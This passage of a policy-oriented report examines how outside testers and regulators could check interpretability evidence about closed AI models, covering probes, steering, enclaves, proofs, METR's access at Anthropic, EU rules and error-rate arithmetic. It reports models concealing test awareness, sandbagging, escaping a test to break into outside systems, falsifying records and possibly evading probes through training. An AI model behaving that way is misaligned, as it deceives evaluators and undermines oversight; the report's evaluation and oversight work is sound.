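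The same arithmetic lets her catch some invented scores. Suppose she sends two probes without constant terms, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and later a third whose coefficients are *w*₁ + 2*w*₂. On every token, the third score should equal the first plus twice the second, apart from rounding. This check would catch a developer that made up its numbers carelessly, but not one that ran all three probes on the wrong model.

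### A model the tester can steer

A steerable endpoint would let the tester change a model's activations but send back only text, so the developer need not release any activations.

The developer could offer a fixed set of steered versions of the model, such as the one Apollo Research has requested, which suppresses the model's suspicion that it is being tested. But testers would have to accept the company's choice of steering direction and its side effects, and they would need at least to be able to vary the steering strength.

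A more flexible endpoint would let a tester supply the contrasting prompts herself. The developer's server would compute the direction from them without showing her the numbers. She could then avoid some side effects, for example by choosing prompts that describe equally dangerous situations. But she could also use the endpoint to suppress refusals, so a developer would presumably offer it only to testers it already trusted with a helpful-only model.

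Anthropic already steers its own models, so the basic technique is not an obstacle. However, as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outsider who had tried this kind of access on a closed model.

### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, which the developer and the tester can check before they send anything. The developer supplies the weights, the tester supplies the questions, and only the outputs they have agreed on leave the enclave. This would suit a government that wants to test a model on secret knowledge of weapons without showing its questions to the company.

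The encryption does not determine how much output is safe to release. A program that returned every activation would release 13 GB per transcript even inside an enclave. Both sides also have to inspect the program in advance, so the tester may need fresh approval for each new idea. That is tolerable for a fixed test that an institute repeats on each new model, but it is a poor way to search for an unknown flaw.

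Hurel and colleagues list enclaves among the developer's defences against theft, along with "no-export" environments, which data can't leave. But Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. They expect that such privacy tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can use them reliably at scale.

A cryptographic proof addresses a different worry, that the developer might not have run what it says it ran. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The tester then specifies a computation, such as running the model on a given transcript and applying a probe at layer 40. The developer returns the score with a proof that running this computation with the committed weights produces that score. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", the tester learns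 nothing else about the weights.

She still needs evidence that the committed weights belong to the model that customers use, since a company could commit to a better-behaved one. She could ask for proofs that the committed weights produced a random sample of ordinary customer answers. The proof shows only that the probe's result was computed correctly, so it would be valid even if the probe raised a false alarm, for example because it reacts to double negatives.

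The arithmetic is also enormous. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, or 700 trillion for a 10,000-token transcript, and proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. The tester could save most of this by asking for proofs of only some results. Suppose the developer has to commit to 1,000 scores before it learns which ones she will check, and it has falsified 100 of them. If she picks 30 at random, the chance that she catches at least one false score is about

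1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

or 96%. This greatly reduces the number of proofs, though each one remains expensive.

### METR inside Anthropic

The most developed arrangements in practice rely on people. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

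Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but the search left out some transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these, and a fourth incident among them, while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

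An investigator with this kind of access could check a company's interpretability results without receiving any activations. For example, Anthropic reported that its analyses weakly suggested that an unreleased research model had rationalised the evidence to continue its task. The investigator could ask staff how many analyses they had tried, whether any had pointed the other way, and what the same tools showed on harmless transcripts. She could discover a good deal of selective reporting this way. But if the company had never run the experiment she wanted, she would have to persuade someone there to run it.

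In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

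The terms of access can limit what outsiders publish. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication but can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers the removals justified. One of the categories is the architecture of Anthropic's models. This could seriously restrict interpretability work, because it is hard to explain a finding about a particular layer, or let anyone else repeat it, without describing some of the architecture.

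METR's reviews of Anthropic this autumn show that outside reviewers given deeper access can end up publishing less of their evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes saw only the company's internal risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it had seen extensive private data. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

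METR seems to have kept its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Government institute staff working in a developer's offices would have to put sensitive test questions on the company's machines, so the institute might do better to use the premises for interpretability and run its secret weapons-related tests elsewhere. On-site work is also hard for others to repeat. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

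### Practising on open-weight models

Testers can develop their methods on open-weight models before asking a developer for anything. This lets them find faults in their software before the short testing period begins, and they may learn that they need less data. If a probe works nearly as well with one layer as with 80, they can request 164 MB per transcript instead of 13 GB.

Findings from an open model may not carry over to a closed one. A probe's coefficients certainly won't, and layers at the same relative depth may have different functions in different models. Even between two Llama models, the UK institute saw scores shift so much that the old threshold became useless. Closed frontier models may also have been trained in ways that no open model has, and may be better at recognising tests.

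How a model came to deceive may matter more than who made it. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. A tester who practises only on models told to lie could therefore be badly overconfident even before she moves on to a closed model.

An outside researcher can get a fairer estimate of whether her procedure will work on a closed model by first settling all of it, including how she picks the layer and the threshold, on several open models from different developers. She then applies it unchanged to an open model she has not used. If it fails there, she has little reason to expect it to work on Claude or GPT. If it succeeds, she has a specific request to take to a developer.

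An outside team could start with a very small request. It could send Anthropic a procedure for training a probe and ask for the probe's score on each token of a transcript Anthropic has already published, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Neither side would have to reveal a confidential transcript, and the scores would take up about 20 kB for every 10,000 tokens. The UK institute, AISI, could help standardise such requests. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers on best practice but says it is not seeking to impose requirements on them.

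## Whether a regulator can rely on interpretability evidence it cannot check

Outsiders can study a closed model's internals only if the developer agrees or the law requires it to give them access. European law goes furthest in requiring this. But even a European regulator will mostly receive the developer's own conclusions about what happened inside a model and will rarely be able to repeat the analysis, so it has to decide how far to trust evidence from the company it regulates.

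### Who can demand to see inside a model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risks", such as helping people build biological weapons, enabling large cyberattacks, or escaping human control. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice or show compliance in other ways. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

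That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to give their evaluation teams "adequate access" to a model, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients, logits, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The next appendix gives independent outside evaluators adequate access under the same provision, and the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also treats the list as applying to them. The text of the Code therefore already contains much of the parity between developers' teams and outside evaluators that Apollo Research and AVERI called for in May 2026.

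The qualification "as appropriate" weakens this considerably. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched their three access levels to these three standards. On their reading, a developer could provide only black-box access and call it best practice. They suggest that full white-box access might suit cases where a model's release depends on the evaluation, which is when a regulator would most want it.

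Outside evaluators have a stronger claim to fine-tuning. The Code of Practice requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, to bring out a model's abilities and to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. A tester who isn't allowed to fine-tune the model could reasonably argue that she can't meet this standard.

Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Once a model is on the market, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and its least restricted version. The Code does not list activations for this stage.

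These evaluators are separate from the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, which receives a written report on each model. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access that inside and outside evaluators had. The AI Office can therefore find out whether outside evaluators saw any activations. But if a company reports a reassuring result from a probe, the samples only let the Office read some of the transcripts, not rerun the probe.

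Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to ask for access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention activations, but this wording seems broad enough to cover them.

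American rules give outsiders much less access. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as their legislatures passed them in 2025, require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, but neither gives the state a right to examine a model's activations. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

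The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments the White House announced do not include access to model internals. Each company will choose its own auditor, and what that auditor may examine presumably depends on the contract. The UK institute cannot compel a company to share a model, let alone its activations.

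### How developers have used interpretability before release

Under the Code, the developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable and then justifies the decision to the AI Office. So interpretability evidence is likely to reach a regulator as part of a company's case for a release it has already decided on. Two of Anthropic's releases show what such evidence might look like.

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model to suppress this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. A regulator who saw only the model's outputs would have had no reason to doubt the 0% result.

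The 8% is also uncertain. The post calls the correction partial, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if the steering made the model less cautious in general as well as less suspicious. Google DeepMind's team had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, but it was describing Anthropic's experiment and had not repeated it.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, to audit Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked such findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts. The tool also helped explain why the model sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. According to *AI safety at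 the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the researchers traced this to malformed training data.

The finding about the Russian replies is the easier kind for a regulator to use. Once the tool had pointed to the training data, anyone with access to that data could look for the fault directly, so the tool's reliability no longer mattered much. A claim that the model internally represented its situation as a possible test without saying so cannot be checked independently in this way, so its value depends on the tool's error rate.

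Anthropic did measure something close to a false alarm rate. The LessWrong summary reports that the tool found signs of test awareness in 4% of transcripts from ordinary use, and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. The model had never mentioned a test in seven of those ten. Suppose that all of the 4% are false alarms and that the tool catches 80% of real cases, which is an invented figure. If a share *p* of transcripts involve real awareness, the tool will flag

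0.80*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*)

of them. A reading of 5% then implies that *p* is only about 1.3%, while a reading of 16% implies that it is about 16%. A regulator should therefore take little from a reading just above 5%, though a much higher one would be informative. The readings also moved as expected when researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic, which is some evidence that the tool was tracking something real.

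Anthropic released both models, so the findings did not block either release. Governments have had less of this evidence, and a government that wanted to cite it would probably have to get it from the developer.

Outside investigators may have to work without interpretability evidence even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In the personal blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. The investigators relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR judged that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of those it evaluated, always on a small scale.

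METR also reported that it could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. A right to see activations is of little use if nobody can run the model any more. The Code of Practice requires developers to keep documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years, but does not list the model itself among the things they must keep. To check an interpretability result later, a regulator needs the developer to preserve both the weights and the transcripts, which together are enough to reproduce the activations.

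### What full access has not solved

Anthropic's interpretability team has full access to Claude, but it still does not rely on its tools alone. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks fully. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

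The team has not concluded that outputs and written reasoning are good enough either. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey expects monitoring based on outputs and written reasoning to get worse as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes better tools for reading activations more urgent.

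A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) had similarly warned that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". This warning applied to monitoring in general, including methods that only read text.

Even with complete access to a model's internals, a regulator would have interpretability tools that their makers would not rely on alone. Those tools could still be useful, because a regulator does not need them as a primary defence. A monitor that guards a model in daily use has to catch nearly everything, whereas evidence for a release decision can help by changing the regulator's estimate of how likely the model is to be safe. To adjust that estimate, the regulator has to know roughly how often the tool is wrong.

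### How often an alarm would be right

The UK institute's July 2025 studies provide a pair of error rates. When the institute told a Llama model to sandbag on hacking exercises, its probe caught 88% of the sandbagging transcripts and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. Suppose that a regulator applies a test with these error rates to every new model, and that 2% of models sandbag. The share of alarms that are right is

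(0.02 × 0.88) / (0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.0176 / 0.0372 ≈ 0.47

or about 47%. Out of 1,000 models, 20 would be sandbagging and the test would catch about 18 of them. It would also accuse about 20 of the 980 honest ones.

The 2% base rate is an assumption, since nobody knows how many models sandbag. The error rates come from transcripts of a single model, and only 17 of those transcripts counted as sandbagging. The answer depends heavily on both the base rate and the rate of false alarms:

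| Share of models that sandbag | Alarms that are right, with 1% false positives | With 2% | With 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15% | 8% | 3% |
| 2% | 64% | 47% | 26% |
| 20% | 96% | 92% | 81% |

If the test finds no sign of sandbagging, the chance that the model is sandbagging falls from 2% to about 0.25%. The test helps, but most of the reassurance comes from the initial assumption that sandbagging is rare.

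The error rates for a real sandbagger are probably worse, because the Llama model was following an instruction. In the institute's later work on models *trained* to lie, Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of only 52%. A test that flagged 6% of sandbaggers and 2% of honest models would have the same balanced accuracy. If 2% of the models tested were sandbaggers, only about 6% of the models it flagged would be.

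The calculation also uses error rates for individual transcripts, but the regulator has to judge a model. If it ran the probe on an honest model's transcripts from all 78 hacking exercises, and the errors were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The regulator would do better to count the alarms. An honest model would set off one or two on average, while a model that held back on 17 of the exercises would set off about 16.

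The errors are often not independent, so collecting more data may not cancel them out. In the 2025 auditing game, more transcripts would only have made the honest model with the double negatives look guiltier.

Whether 47% is good enough depends on what the regulator does next. If it thinks that letting a sandbagging model through is ten times as bad as delaying an honest one, it should delay a model whenever the chance of sandbagging is above about 9%. After an alarm, that chance is well above 9% if 2% of models sandbag, but just below it if only 0.2% do. The decision could therefore depend on the share of models that sandbag, which nobody has measured.

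The regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by treating an alarm as a reason to run another test. Fine-tuning the model on a correct demonstration and measuring its abilities again would be far less disruptive than blocking a release, and the result would not depend on anyone's interpretation of the activations.

### Three ways to use evidence from inside a model

A regulator without its own access can accept the developer's findings, ask an outsider to repeat them through limited access, or ignore them and decide on the model's behaviour with a safety margin. These options differ as follows:

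| | Accept the developer's findings | Have an outsider repeat them | Decide on behaviour, with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | None | Partial, since the developer still runs the model | High, if the tester designs the tests |
| Repeatability | Only by the developer | Good, while the developer keeps the model and the interface available | Good, for anyone who can query the same version |
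| Known error rates | Only those the developer measures and reports | Measurable on models with planted flaws, but only roughly | Measurable for hidden abilities, much harder for hidden intentions |
| Can the developer contest the result? | It rarely needs to, and outsiders can't | Yes, by running the same procedure | Yes, by showing that the margin is too wide |

#### Accepting the developer's findings

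Accepting the developer's word takes the least work, and sometimes it is reasonable. The finding about Sonnet 4.5 made Anthropic's model look worse, so the company had little motive to invent it. A regulator can give such admissions more weight than reassurances, much as courts do with statements against the speaker's own interest. But a developer that expects regulators to act on its admissions has less reason to look for problems.

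Reassuring findings have the opposite problem, since a company can keep trying until it gets one. Suppose it runs ten independent probes on a model that is in fact sandbagging, and each has an 88% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one finds nothing is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

or 72%, and the company could report that one alone. Real probes on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance would be lower. The Code of Practice guards against this by requiring all relevant results, and it obliges the developer to give the AI Office the report without redactions unless national security laws require them. However, the Office may find it hard to discover an analysis that the company never mentioned.

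Relying on a probe could also make it less reliable. The developer controls both the probe and the training, so if a release depends on a low deception score, the developer has a reason to train the model until the score is low. That training might make the model more honest, or it might just make deception harder for the probe to detect. Developers try to avoid rewarding or punishing the chain of thought for the same reason. A regulator that relied on activations would want assurance that nobody had trained against the probe, deliberately or not, and that assurance would also have to come from the developer.

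#### Having an outsider repeat the work

An outside tester can repeat the analysis without holding the weights, for instance with a remote probe. The tester could also work inside the company to test its safety claims, as *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes in describing a pilot with OpenAI.

Repeating the developer's procedure catches invented or selectively reported numbers, but it does not show that the procedure measures the right thing. If the probe flags double negatives as deception, the outsider will reproduce the error. She needs to be able to choose some of the transcripts herself, including harmless ones that the probe might wrongly flag. The institutes could practise this beforehand, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models.

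This approach is also fairer to the developer than a secret government test would be. If the outsider's probe raises an alarm, the company can run the same procedure, find the words that triggered it and offer a harmless explanation. The outsider can then check that explanation on new transcripts containing the same words. The testers in the auditing game had no developer to ask.

The hardest requirement to meet is a known error rate. The best way to measure one is to test the whole procedure on a mix of honest models and models with planted flaws, without telling the testers which is which. Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit this way in an experiment on overt saboteurs, described on its *Alignment Science Blog*. But a perfect record on only two honest models is weak evidence, because a procedure that wrongly flagged three-quarters of honest models would still clear both about 6%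 of the time.

To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 2%, an auditor would have to test 149 honest models without accusing any of them:

0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05

Testing a method on 20 honest models without a false alarm would show only that its false-alarm rate was probably below about 14%. Developers could produce that many variants of a small model, as *AuditBench* did. Doing so with a frontier model would be much more expensive, and the results would still provide little evidence about flaws that nobody had thought to plant. Regulators are therefore unlikely to have precise error rates for judging whole models in the next few years, whoever does the testing.

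#### Relying on behaviour, with a safety margin

A regulator can do without interpretability by assuming that a model is more capable than it appeared in testing. The Code of Practice already requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The developer chooses the margin's size and must justify it to the AI Office.

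The auditing game suggests how large such a margin would have to be. Suppose a regulator wants to restrict any model that can solve half of the 78 hacking exercises. Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, scored 31% without its password and 58% with it. If the regulator had added a ten-point margin to the lower score, Cedar would have been rated at 41% and allowed through. A 20-point margin would have raised the rating to 51%, enough to restrict Cedar, but the regulator would then also have restricted an honest model that scored 35% and could do no better.

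Testers can use a smaller margin more safely if they fine-tune the model first. Cedar scored 59% after training on one correct demonstration, so it would have exceeded the limit even without a margin. This is the strongest case for the behavioural approach. Testers outside the company would need a fine-tuning interface, but they would not need to see the model's activations.

Margins are much less useful for judging how a model will tend to behave. If a model commits no sabotage in 300 independent tests, a regulator can be 95% confident that the model's rate of sabotage in such tests is below 1%. That bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there. Nobody could have worked out from Sonnet 4.5's outputs how much its rate needed correcting. A regulator could add eight points to every future model's score, but it would have no good reason to expect the next model to need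 the same correction.

A regulator could instead limit the damage a misjudged model could do. The Code's examples include offering a model only to vetted users at first and widening access as evidence from real use comes in. This still exposes the first users to some risk. It also would not have helped with the July 2026 incidents, which took place during tests.

A regulator could also use the margin to obtain better access. The Code requires a developer that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. The same principle could apply to internals, so that a company would have to let an outsider repeat its interpretability work to get credit for reassuring evidence, or face the wider margin. As Cen and Alur argued about audits in general, developers disclose more when the auditor's starting presumption is against them.

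Companies would then have a reason to give access to activations even where no law mentions them. But this gives a regulator leverage only if it can restrict or delay a release. The European Commission has that power, and the UK institute does not.
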